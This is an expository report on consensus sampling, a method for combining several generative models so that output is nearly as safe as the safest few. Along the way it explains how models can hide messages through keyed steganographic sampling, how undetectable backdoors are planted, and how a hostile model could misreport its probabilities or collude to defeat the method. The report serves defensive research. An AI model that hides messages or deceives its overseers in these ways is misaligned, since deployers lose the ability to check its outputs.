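# Combining the outputs of several AI models when some may be unsafe

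## Why combine several models when some may be unsafe

Generative AI models produce text, code or images in response to a request (the prompt). An organisation that puts such a model into use (the deployer) normally chooses one model and relies on tests to judge its safety. Other methods run several models on the same prompt and combine their outputs. The aim is a result nearly as safe as the safest few models, even though the deployer cannot tell which those are. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops the central method, consensus sampling, which draws candidate outputs one at a time and tends to return only those that enough of the models could plausibly have written.

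### Three code-writing models

Suppose a company wants a model to write the function that checks its password-reset links. It has three models from three suppliers. One of them may be malicious and, on requests like this, may write code that works and passes the company's tests but also lets in anyone who knows a certain string. The company has reason to believe that at least two of the models are safe, but it doesn't know which ones.

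The three models are the pool, and k is their number, so k = 3. For a fixed prompt a model has no single answer. It has a probability for every possible complete output, and these probabilities make up its output distribution, written p_i for model i. Let U be the set of unsafe outputs, here all code with a hidden way in. The risk of model i is the probability that it produces something in U:

p_i(U) = the sum of p_i(y) over all outputs y in U.

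Here is the case with invented numbers and only three possible outputs.

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean code, first version | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Clean code, second version | 0.399999 | 0.499999 | 0.05 |
| Code with a hidden way in | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.9 |

Models A and B each have a risk of one in a million, and model C has a risk of 0.9. A "safe" model is one whose risk on this prompt is very low, though not necessarily zero. The subset size, s, is the number of models the deployer assumes to be safe, so s = 2.

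The guarantee that Kalai and colleagues prove holds for every possible set U of unsafe outputs at once, so nobody has to know U. The company can benefit from the guarantee without being able to recognise or even define a backdoor. The combined system has its own output distribution, q, and can also abstain, or return no output, which counts as safe. A system that always abstains therefore has zero risk but is useless, and much of the difficulty lies in avoiding that outcome.

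### How a model scores an output

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that ends the output.

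The same machinery gives the probability of a complete output. One feeds the model the finished text, reads off the probability it gave to each token in its place, and multiplies:

p(y) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × ...

If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. The approach is possible because a model can calculate this probability for text it didn't write. For example, model A can score code that model C wrote.

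The product of the token probabilities is tiny for any long output. Two hundred tokens with an average probability of one half give about 10⁻⁶⁰, and this number alone doesn't show whether the output is safe. Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the same output is more informative. If model C gives its own code a probability a million times higher than A and B do, something about that code is peculiar to C, even if the code looks harmless. Adam Kalai (2025), in a talk with the same title as the paper, pointed out that people, unlike models, cannot look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat. To make the comparison, the deployer needs the models' true probabilities, which a commercial service may not supply.

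### What inspection can miss

Reading the code, or having another AI read it, can catch many faults without combining models. The reason to combine models is that some faults provably can't be caught this way. The clearest example is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

Language models are well suited to hiding messages because they make many random choices, and *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) shows how to use those choices. In a simplified case, every token is a 0 or a 1, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.7 at some position. An ordinary sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if the number is at most 0.7. Zamir's sampler instead computes the number from a secret key, the position in the text and the next symbol of the message. It uses a pseudorandom function, so no feasible calculation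 can distinguish the numbers from random ones without the key. A 1 still comes up 70% of the time, and the text is as good as before. Somebody with the key can recover each symbol by recomputing the numbers for every possible symbol and checking which fit the tokens. An error-correcting code repairs occasional misreadings. In a demonstration, Llama 2 wrote an email asking a professor for an easier exam, with the user's initials hidden in it as ten bits.

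The result holds only if the observer lacks the key and has a feasible amount of computing power, and if pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers generally assume. The output must also contain enough randomness, since a model that always gives the same answer can't vary its output to encode a message. Zamir expects a complete rephrasing to remove the message, though Kalai and colleagues cite newer schemes that survive some paraphrasing.

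*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result under different conditions, in which outputs with a hidden message have exactly the same distribution as outputs without one, so even an observer with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart. The method works because an encrypted message looks like random bits, which a sampler needs to produce any output. The paper also proves that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it pairs encrypted messages with outputs in a way that leaves both distributions unchanged. These results assume that the sender and receiver share a private key, that the sender has a private source of randomness, and that everyone, including the observer, knows the exact distribution of ordinary outputs. In tests with text, speech and image models, the measured difference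 between the distributions with and without a message was about the size of the computer's rounding error.

Comparing probabilities can help because the distributions are identical only on average over keys. Once the key and the message are fixed, the malicious model can produce far fewer outputs, and it gives those few much more probability than an honest model would. A deployer who can query the models can see this difference, unlike an inspector who sees only the text. Kalai and colleagues built an extreme example with an image model, in which the steganographic source gave probability one to its own image and zero to all others. Its images looked ordinary, and the decoder recovered a made-up credit card number from all 150 of them.

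The standard argument that no procedure can always tell whether a program contains a planted vulnerability is older and cruder. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) considers a procedure D that correctly decides whether any program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. Suppose a program runs D on itself and infects other programs if and only if D classifies it as "not a virus". D is then wrong whichever answer it gives, so no procedure can be right about every program. The same argument applies to programs that let in an intruder instead of infecting other programs.

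Cohen's theorem is weaker support for the password case than it first appears, because it only rules out a checker that is right about all programs. Some checker may still be right about one short function, and Cohen himself says that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it. A company could also accept false alarms and refuse all code that it cannot prove harmless. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) makes the general point that a problem can be impossible to solve in theory and still have solutions that work well in practice. Kalai and colleagues cite Cohen to support the claim that planted vulnerabilities can be provably hard to detect, which is true in the worst case. The steganography results are better evidence, because they describe a construction that an adversary can run.

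Adding a separate AI filter around the model does not solve the problem in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are serious computational barriers to filtering either prompts or outputs without access to the model's internals.

### Choosing one model, or averaging them

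Testing the models once and keeping the best may not protect a company that cannot check each output, because a malicious model can be the one that looks best. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a supplier who trains a classifier for a customer, such as a bank that wants to sort loan applications. The supplier can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly. Their construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. Even a tester who can query both the clean and the backdoored version cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, so the two score equally well on every test the bank can run.

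That proof holds when the tester can only query the model. For two kinds of simple model, under further assumptions, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. These results concern classifiers, but *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to models that write text.

Kalai and colleagues also cite a historical warning, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US standards body NIST standardised. In their account, it seemed the most elegant option of its time but turned out to contain a deliberate National Security Agency backdoor. Some people suspected this early; the paper cites a 2007 conference talk by Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson on the possibility of such a backdoor. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a lone "genius" model may also be the malicious one, so a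 safe method has to give up outputs that only one model would produce, including some that are better.

If the company cannot pick the right model, it could pick one at random for each request. This averages the output distributions, so the probability of an output y is (p_1(y) + ... + p_k(y)) / k, and the risk is the average of the k risks. In the invented case, the risk is (0.000001 + 0.000001 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.3, which is 300,000 times the risk of model A. A model that is always unsafe adds 1/k to the average risk however safe the others are, so the company would need a pool of a million models to reduce that contribution to one in a million.

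The mean is the wrong average here because a single extreme value can distort it but barely moves the median. The three probabilities for the code with the backdoor are 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.9. Their mean is about 0.3 and their median is 0.000001.

Requiring exact agreement would also guard against model C. If two models independently write the same output, that is a good reason to trust it even if one of them is malicious, since the other wrote it too. But two models almost never write the same long output. Consensus sampling instead considers how likely the other models were to write the output, which can be done for any output.

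### An assumption from fault-tolerant computing

This approach requires the company to assume that enough of its models are safe. Engineers make a similar assumption when they build reliable computers. Replicated servers and redundant memory keep working when some components fail, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance which ones will fail, only to assume that enough will work. Kalai and colleagues apply this idea to AI models, arguing that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any particular one.

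Under the demanding form of the assumption, faulty components can do anything, including work together against the rest. Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The generals can do so only if no more than about a third of them are traitors. Combining models is easier because the models don't have to agree on a common distribution. The system only has to draw an output that is likely to be safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which proposes a variant of consensus sampling, applies the Byzantine assumption to models. It assumes that most of the models are safe, but that an adversary completely controls the unsafe ones and can give them any output distribution.

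Kalai and colleagues prove that the combined system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where R is the largest number of candidate outputs the system tries. This bound holds even for s = 1, so it does not require a safe majority. With only one safe model, though, an adversary can force the system to abstain every time. Their limit on how often the system abstains requires a majority of the models to be safe and those safe models to give substantial probability to the same outputs.

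### Which dangers this suits

Where the method is worth using depends a good deal on the factor R. With the invented numbers and R = 4, the bound is four in a million, against 0.3 for a random choice. Adam Kalai contrasts this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If a jailbreak works perhaps 5% of the time and the factor is 10, the bound is 50%, which is too weak to be of much use. The method suits harms that a sound model would almost never produce, such as hidden messages and deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Kalai and colleagues class these as misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals other than those its makers intended. They add that making models more capable won't by itself remove this danger, and that few other techniques protect robustly against it, so the extra cost may be acceptable.

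Combining models also works well against backdoors in a minority of them. The sound models still behave normally on the triggering prompt, so an adversary has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. With three models and s = 2, the adversary has to plant it in models from at least two suppliers.

The method cannot protect against flaws that all the models share. Some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them, and in that case there is no safe subset for the guarantee to rely on. Other common-cause failures create the same problem, such as an insecure habit that every model picked up from the same public code. The models then agree on the bad output, which makes the system more likely to return it. The method also cannot address harms that no single output contains, such as unequal treatment of different groups across thousands of answers. Kalai and colleagues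 concede that the assumption of s truly safe models is "neither trivial nor inherently justified", and their method does not provide a way to train such models.

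## Consensus sampling step by step

Suppose there are two models, one of which may be malicious. Model 1 writes an output y. If model 2 gives y at least as much probability as model 1 does, the deployer can reasonably return it, because even if model 1 is malicious, model 2 would have written y at least as often. If model 2 gives y only a hundredth of the probability that model 1 does, the deployer can return it one time in a hundred and otherwise discard it. In both cases, the chance of writing and returning y is the smaller of p_1(y) and p_2(y), the probabilities that models 1 and 2 give y, so neither model can make an output more common than the other would have. Kalai and colleagues extend this comparison to k models.

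### The median of the scores

With three models, the most obvious extension is to take the median of their probabilities. In the example below, k = 3, s = 2, and only four outputs are possible, of which D is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are the safe ones, but the deployer doesn't know this. The numbers are invented to illustrate the method, so the results calculated from them, here and below, don't come from any of the papers.

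| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.19 |
| D (unsafe) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The medians add up to 0.80, so dividing each by 0.80 turns them into probabilities. A system that followed this distribution would return D 1.25% of the time, although model 3 outputs it 90% of the time.

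Kalai and colleagues prove a general bound for this rule. Let S be the set of safe models, and suppose they are a majority. Then

risk of the median rule ≤ (sum of the risks of the models in S) / (overlap of S).

The overlap is the probability that the safe models share. It equals the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any model in S gives to that output. For models 1 and 2, the overlap is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.80, so the bound is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%.

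The proof uses the fact that the unsafe models are a minority, so the median score of any output lies between the lowest and highest scores the safe models give it. The median of each unsafe output is therefore at most the safe models' highest score, which is at most the sum of their scores. The medians of all unsafe outputs then add up to at most the sum of the safe models' risks. The median of every output is also at least the safe models' lowest score, so the medians of all outputs add up to at least the overlap. Dividing the first total by the second gives the bound.

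The median rule has three shortcomings. Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution, and the obvious method requires calculating the median for every possible text. The rule also requires a majority of the models to be safe. Finally, its bound depends on how much the safe models overlap, which the deployer can't calculate without knowing which models are safe.

That last shortcoming can be disastrous. Suppose model 1 writes A 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, model 2 writes B 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, and model 3 always writes D. A and B each have a median probability of zero, because only one model ever writes each of them. D has the only nonzero median, 0.01. Dividing by the total raises that 0.01 to 1, so the system always returns D, even though two of the three models almost never write it.

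### The algorithm

Consensus sampling never rescales the scores in this way. The deployer chooses the subset size s and the number of rounds R. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability of y under all k models.
3. Return y with probability (mean of the s smallest scores) / (mean of all k scores).
4. If y is rejected, start a new round. After R rejections, abstain.

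The fraction in step 3 can't exceed 1, because the mean of the smallest scores is never greater than the mean of all of them. The denominator can't be zero, because the model that generated y must have assigned it a positive probability.

In the four-output example, the fractions are these:

| Output | Mean of all three scores | Mean of the two smallest | Acceptance probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
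| A | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.49 |
| D (unsafe) | 0.307 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

A request might go like this with R = 3. In round one the system picks model 3, which writes D. The three scores are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.90, so the acceptance probability is 0.01 / 0.307, or about 3%. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.4, and rejects D. In round two it picks model 2, which writes C. The acceptance probability is 0.49, the random number is 0.7, and the system also rejects C, although C is harmless. In round three it picks model 1, which writes A. The acceptance probability is 0.75, the random number is 0.2, and the system returns A.

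Over many such requests, the system returns A 46.1% of the time, B 18.4%, C 17.5% and D 1.8%. It abstains the other 16.2% of the time. Picking one of the three models at random and returning its output would give D about 31% of the time.

For real text the scores are far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so a program works with their logarithms. Because the fraction depends only on the ratios between the scores, multiplying them all by the same number does not change it. For example, if three models assign probabilities of 2⁻²⁰⁰, 2⁻²⁰³ and 2⁻²³⁰ to an output, multiplying by 2²⁰⁰ gives 1, 0.125 and practically zero. The mean of the two smallest is 0.0625 and the mean of all three is 0.375, so the acceptance probability is about one in six.

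The algorithm is close to the median rule. Kalai and colleagues note that the same bounds hold if the numerator uses only the s-th smallest score instead of the sum of the s smallest. With three models and s = 2, that score is the median. In the example, this variant returns D only 1.0% of the time but abstains 21.6% of the time. Kalai and colleagues use the mean of the s smallest because they prove it is optimal in a worst-case sense.

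### How often the system abstains

Write f(y) for the mean of all k scores of an output y, and g(y) for the mean of the s smallest. Picking a model at random and drawing from it produces y with probability f(y). The system then accepts y with probability g(y) / f(y). The chance that a given round both draws and accepts y is the product, and f(y) cancels:

f(y) × g(y) / f(y) = g(y).

So model 3 does little to raise the chance of returning D by writing it so often. The system draws D in 31% of rounds as a result, but the probability of accepting D falls in exact proportion, so a round still returns D with probability 0.01.

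Adding g(y) over all outputs gives the probability that a round returns anything at all. This is the acceptance mass, Z. In the example it is 0.250 + 0.100 + 0.095 + 0.010 = 0.455. A round therefore fails with probability 1 − Z. The rounds are independent of one another, so the probability that all R of them fail is

probability of abstention = (1 − Z)^R.

With R = 3, this is 0.545³, or 16.2%. The formula is exact for any set of models. If the pool has no output on which enough models agree, Z is zero and the system always abstains.

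In every round, an accepted output is y with probability g(y) / Z. Adding rounds therefore makes the system answer more often without changing the distribution of its answers. In the example, D makes up 0.01 / 0.455, or 2.2%, of the answers whether R is 3 or 300.

### Why the risk is at most R times that of the safest models

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues is that, for every set U of unsafe outputs,

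q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s models with the lowest risk).

The proof first bounds the probability of returning a single output y. Round one returns y with probability g(y). Round two happens only if round one fails, so it returns y with probability (1 − Z) × g(y), which is at most g(y). The same bound holds for each later round, so the total over R rounds is at most R × g(y). For D in the example, the three rounds contribute 0.01, 0.00545 and 0.00297, which add up to 0.0184, below the bound R × g(D) = 0.03.

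For any set S of s models, g(y) is at most the mean of the scores that the models in S give to y, because g(y) is the mean of the s smallest scores. So q(y) is at most R times the mean of p_i(y) over S.

This inequality holds for every output, so summing it over the outputs in U gives q(U) on the left and R times the average risk of the models in S on the right. S can be any s models, so the bound holds for the s models with the lowest risk, which proves the theorem. In the example, the two safest models each have a risk of 0.01, so the bound is 3 × 0.01, or 3%, and the actual value of q(U) is 1.8%.

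The argument uses the set U only in its last step, which sums over the outputs in U. That step works equally well for any other set of outputs, so the deployer never has to know U. A corresponding bound holds for harms that come in degrees, with the expected amount of harm replacing the probability of an unsafe output, as long as the measure of harm is never negative and has an upper limit.

For a similar reason, the proof doesn't require knowing which models are safe. Whichever they are, their scores add up to at least as much as the s smallest scores. The algorithm only sorts scores and never uses the set S, which appears only in the proof. The s smallest scores can even come from different models for different outputs. In the example, they come from models 2 and 3 for output A, and from models 1 and 2 for output D.

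An earlier version of the paper claims that the i-th lowest risk among the models is always at least the sum of the unsafe outputs' i-th lowest scores. This is true for the lowest rank but can fail for higher ones. In the example, the highest scores for B and C are 0.30 and 0.39, which add up to 0.69, but no model gives the pair more than 0.59. The theorem still holds because it only requires the inequality for the sum over the s lowest ranks, where it is true.

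Kalai and colleagues also give a second description of the algorithm, which makes the factor R easier to understand. A hypothetical procedure draws R outputs, each from a safe model picked at random. It goes through them in order and accepts each with probability g(y) divided by the mean of the safe models' scores. This produces exactly the same distribution as consensus sampling. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires knowing which models are safe. But it shows that an adversary can only influence which of R draws from safe models the system returns, or whether it returns any. If a safe model writes something unsafe once in a million draws, R draws contain something unsafe at most R times in a million.

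*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* says that the risk equals the bound only if R = 1 and the unsafe models give every unsafe output at least as much probability as the safe models do. It calls the second condition extremely difficult to satisfy in practice, but model 3 in the example satisfies it easily, assigning 0.90 where the safe models assign 0.01. When there are many unsafe outputs, the adversary has to match the safe models on all of them, but the safe models give these outputs very little probability in total, so matching them takes almost none of the adversary's own probability. The main obstacle is knowing which unsafe outputs the safe models might produce. A deployer who can't rule out that an adversary knows this should plan on the full bound.

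The bound also counts every abstention as safe, which matters when the system abstains often. Suppose again that model 1 writes mostly A, model 2 writes mostly B, and model 3 always writes D. The median rule always returned D. Consensus sampling with R = 3 returns D about 3% of the time, consistent with the theorem, and abstains the rest of the time. Since D is the only answer it ever gives, someone who kept resubmitting the request until they got an answer would always receive the unsafe one.

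### The cost in model calls

Each round takes one draw and k scorings, so a request takes at most R draws and R × k scorings, or 3 draws and 9 scorings in the example. The average is lower because the system stops at the first accepted output. The expected number of rounds is (1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z, which is about 1.8 here. An average request therefore takes about 1.8 draws and 5.5 scorings, compared with one draw for a single model.

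The model that writes y calculates the probability of each token as it goes, so only the other k − 1 models still need to score y. Scoring is also usually faster than writing, because a model has to write tokens one after another but can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. A deployer who cares more about speed than the amount of computation can run all the rounds in parallel and return the first candidate, in round order, that passes.

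For a fixed pool, Kalai and colleagues describe the computation required as growing in proportion to R. It is small for R = 3 but large when the models rarely agree. If Z is one in a million, the system needs about a million rounds to have a good chance of answering, which also multiplies the risk bound by a million.

### Where the method came from

Consensus sampling developed from a method in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which was meant to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. In the US and many other countries, infringement requires both access to the original and substantial similarity to it. A model that has never seen a poem can match it only by accident. The method therefore compares the deployed model with a "safe" model trained without the protected work.

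They call the resulting property near access-freeness. For a prompt x and a protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. The deployed model p is near access-free within b bits if, for every work C and every output y that p can produce,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^b × safe_C(y | x).

(Vyas and colleagues write k for the number of bits, but this report uses b because k already stands for the number of models.) Summing over all outputs that resemble C shows that p produces such outputs at most 2^b times as often as a model that never saw C. Kalai and colleagues' bound has the same form, with R in place of 2^b and the average of the s safest models in place of safe_C. Three rounds therefore correspond to about 1.6 bits.

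Because the bound is relative to a safe model, it can hold without protecting anything. If the prompt is "print the following text", followed by the whole of a protected work, even the safe model prints the work. Consensus sampling likewise gives no protection when a prompt makes even the safest models produce something unsafe.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues use two models for all of them. They split the training data into two parts so that each protected work appears in only one, and train a model on each part. For any given work, at least one model has never seen it. If a work may appear in up to m items of the training data, m + 1 parts are enough, because at least one part will not contain it.

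The CP-Δ algorithm then combines the two models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. (This version is for the strict definition above. For a looser one, based on the average of the log ratio, CP-Δ multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root.) Suppose each model produces its own memorised text half the time and otherwise follows a distribution that they share. The smaller probability is zero for both memorised texts, so the combined model never produces either and keeps the shared part intact.

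The factor in CP-Δ's guarantee is 1 divided by the overlap of the two models. For models 1 and 2 of the four-output example, the overlap is 0.80, so any output or set of outputs is at most 1.25 times as likely under CP-Δ as under either model. Kalai and colleagues describe CP-Δ as analogous to their algorithm with s = 1, where g(y) is the smallest score any model gives y.

CP-Δ divides by a sum over every possible output. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, call this calculation intractable for whole sequences. Vyas and colleagues had already proposed an algorithm that avoids it, called CP-k. It draws an output from some model, such as one trained on all the data, and keeps it only if its probability under that model is at most 2^b times its probability under each of the two partial models. Otherwise it draws again.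 A smoother version accepts an output with a probability that falls gradually as the model's probability for it rises relative to the partial models' probabilities. With b = 0 and draws from one of the two partial models, the smoother version produces exactly the CP-Δ distribution and is the same as the two-model rule from the start of this section. Consensus sampling adopts this method of drawing and rejecting outputs.

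Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on small colour images. They added copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard training set, until the copies made up about 2% of it. A model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures. They then split the data, with one of the pictures in each half, and applied CP-k with b = 500. None of 2,000 sampled images resembled either picture, and the algorithm rejected only about 3.5% of draws.

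A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ can still give a useful bound if the unwanted output is unlikely enough. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model that never saw a particular picture would produce it exactly with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying this by 2⁵⁰¹ (the guarantee adds a little for the rejected draws) gives a result below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. They note that this covers only exact copies. For most safety problems, a much smaller factor makes the bound useless. If a sound model writes a vulnerability once in a million times, a factor of 2²⁰ already raises the bound to about 1, which rules nothing out. The exceptions are harms that need a long, exact coincidence, such as a hidden message of many bits.

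In their language experiment, Vyas and colleagues applied CP-Δ one token at a time, using two models with 350 million parameters each. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.2. The average bound per token was about 7% of the uncertainty in the token. They infer that the chance of copying a passage falls exponentially with its length, under assumptions they say won't strictly hold.

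When the limit applies to each token, the permitted total grows with the length of the text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a more recent copyright method, moves each token's distribution from a safe model towards a stronger but riskier one and limits the divergence at each step. The paper uses these limits to prove a near access-freeness guarantee for the whole text. But *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) finds that, at the published setting, this guarantee is empty for every protected passage in its tests, because a text of T tokens has T times the allowance of one token. It also notes that a rule which selects among complete outputs of the safe model avoids this problem. Consensus sampling avoids it too, since its factor is R at any length. Longer outputs instead affect Z, which makes abstention more likely.

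### What changed when the models could be hostile

In the copyright setting, one honest developer trains both models and arranges the data so that, for each work, at least one of them is safe. Kalai and colleagues allow some of the models to belong to an adversary, and they assume that s models are safe. This difference affects several parts of the method.

Consensus sampling drops the division by the total. That division ensures CP-Δ always gives an answer, but when two models hardly overlap, it scales up the little they share. Suppose we pair the safe model 1 with a hostile model that always writes D. The smaller probability is zero for A, B and C and 0.01 for D, so dividing by the total of 0.01 makes D certain. The guarantee technically holds, because its factor is 1 / 0.01 = 100 and 100 times 1% is 100%, but the adversary has chosen that factor. In consensus sampling the deployer chooses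 it by setting R, and the system abstains if no answer is accepted within R rounds. With s = 1 and R = 3, the same two models would give D about 3% of the time and no answer otherwise.

This weakness can matter even without an adversary. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that for some training methods CP-Δ reproduces a protected work word for word when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't cover. Suppose one model has memorised the work and always writes it, while the other wasn't trained on it and spreads its probability evenly over a million texts, including the work. The smaller of the two probabilities is positive only for the work, so dividing by the total makes the work certain. Consensus sampling with s = 1 would return it at most R times in a million. Cohen also shows that a user can extract a work piece by piece with a series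 of prompts, each of which stays within the limit. A cap on rounds doesn't prevent this, because Kalai and colleagues' bound also applies to one prompt at a time.

The subset size s is also new. CP-Δ uses the smallest score, which suits two honest models. With a hostile model in the pool, that score can be zero for every good output, so the system hardly ever answers. Averaging the s smallest scores lets the system return an output when the other models support it. In the four-output example, model 3 gives B and C a score of zero, but the system still returns them 36% of the time.

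*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* objects that colluding models can still do serious damage by giving safe outputs very low probability, which lowers the acceptance probability of those outputs relative to unsafe ones. In the example, the worst model 3 can do is put all its probability on D. The acceptance mass then falls from 0.455 to 0.405, abstention rises from 16% to 21%, and D comes out 1.9% of the time instead of 1.8%. The objection is right about usefulness, and the loss can be much greater when the safe models overlap less. It is weaker as an argument about safety, because it compares acceptance probabilities without considering how often the system draws each output. If model 3 lowered its probability for D to 0.01, the system would accept D every time it was drawn, but would draw it in only 1% of rounds.

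Finally, the proof fails if a hostile model misreports its scores. It relies on f(y) cancelling, which happens only if each model writes outputs as often as its stated probabilities imply. Suppose model 3 writes D 90% of the time but reports a score of 0.01 for it. All three scores are then 0.01, the acceptance probability is 1, and the system returns D in 31% of first rounds. Kalai and colleagues exclude such misreporting from their analysis but describe a partial safeguard. The deployer can request the probabilities for the next token, check that they add up to 1, and draw the token from them directly. A model can then produce D often only by stating a high probability for it, so the comparison with the other models works as intended.

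## Choosing which models go into the pool

The risk bound of consensus sampling helps only if at least s of the k models are safe. The algorithm can't check this, so the deployer has to make it likely by choosing the models well. How likely it is depends on how likely each model is to be unsafe, and on whether several of them are likely to be unsafe together.

### What another model adds

Suppose a company has five models and thinks each has a 10% chance of being unsafe on the requests it cares about. If these chances are independent, finding out that one model is unsafe doesn't change the odds for the others. The probability that exactly j of the five are unsafe is then

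(number of ways to pick j models out of 5) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5 − j).

This gives a probability of 0.590 that none of the five models is unsafe, 0.328 that exactly one is and 0.073 that exactly two are. So at least four are safe with probability 0.919, and at least three with probability 0.991.

If there is also a 2% chance that something makes all five models unsafe at once, and the first calculation holds in the other 98% of cases, the probability of at least three safe models falls to 0.98 × 0.991, or about 0.972. The chance that the company is wrong to assume s = 3 more than triples, from 0.9% to 2.8%, and most of it comes from the common cause.

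The table shows how likely a pool is to have a safe majority as it grows.

| Models in the pool | Safe models needed | Independent failures only | With a 2% common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.972 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.991 | 0.972 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.997 | 0.977 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

The third column approaches 1, but the last can never exceed 0.98, because in 2% of cases every model is unsafe, including any that the company adds. The company can raise that limit only by finding enough models that the common cause doesn't affect.

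Even without a common cause, adding a model can make a safe majority less likely. A majority of six is four, so a pool of six tolerates only two unsafe models, the same as a pool of five, and the probability of a safe majority drops from 0.991 to 0.984. If the company kept s at 3, the probability of having enough safe models would rise to 0.999, but the proven limit on abstention would no longer apply, because it requires s to be a majority of the pool.

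Adding weak models can also do harm. If the company has three models that each have a 10% chance of being unsafe and adds two that each have a 40% chance, the probability of a safe majority falls from 0.972 to 0.943.

Adding copies of a model is worse. Suppose the three models are A, B and C, and the company unknowingly adds two copies of C under other names. Three of the five models are now C, so the majority is safe exactly when C is safe, which has probability 0.9, the same as for a single model.

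### Evidence that failures coincide

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a voter takes the majority's output. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

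Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised to remove ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted 28th program.

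Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Knight and Leveson's suspicion that people working separately still make the same mistakes on difficult problems. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

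*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It combined 23 models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million trials, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of these joint failures came from a few bugs that recurred across tools and languages, many of them caused by hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using a different coding tool or programming language is therefore not enough to make failures independent.

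Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, voting would have cut that number to less than one.

For language models answering questions, the largest body of evidence comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time. Random choices among each question's three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

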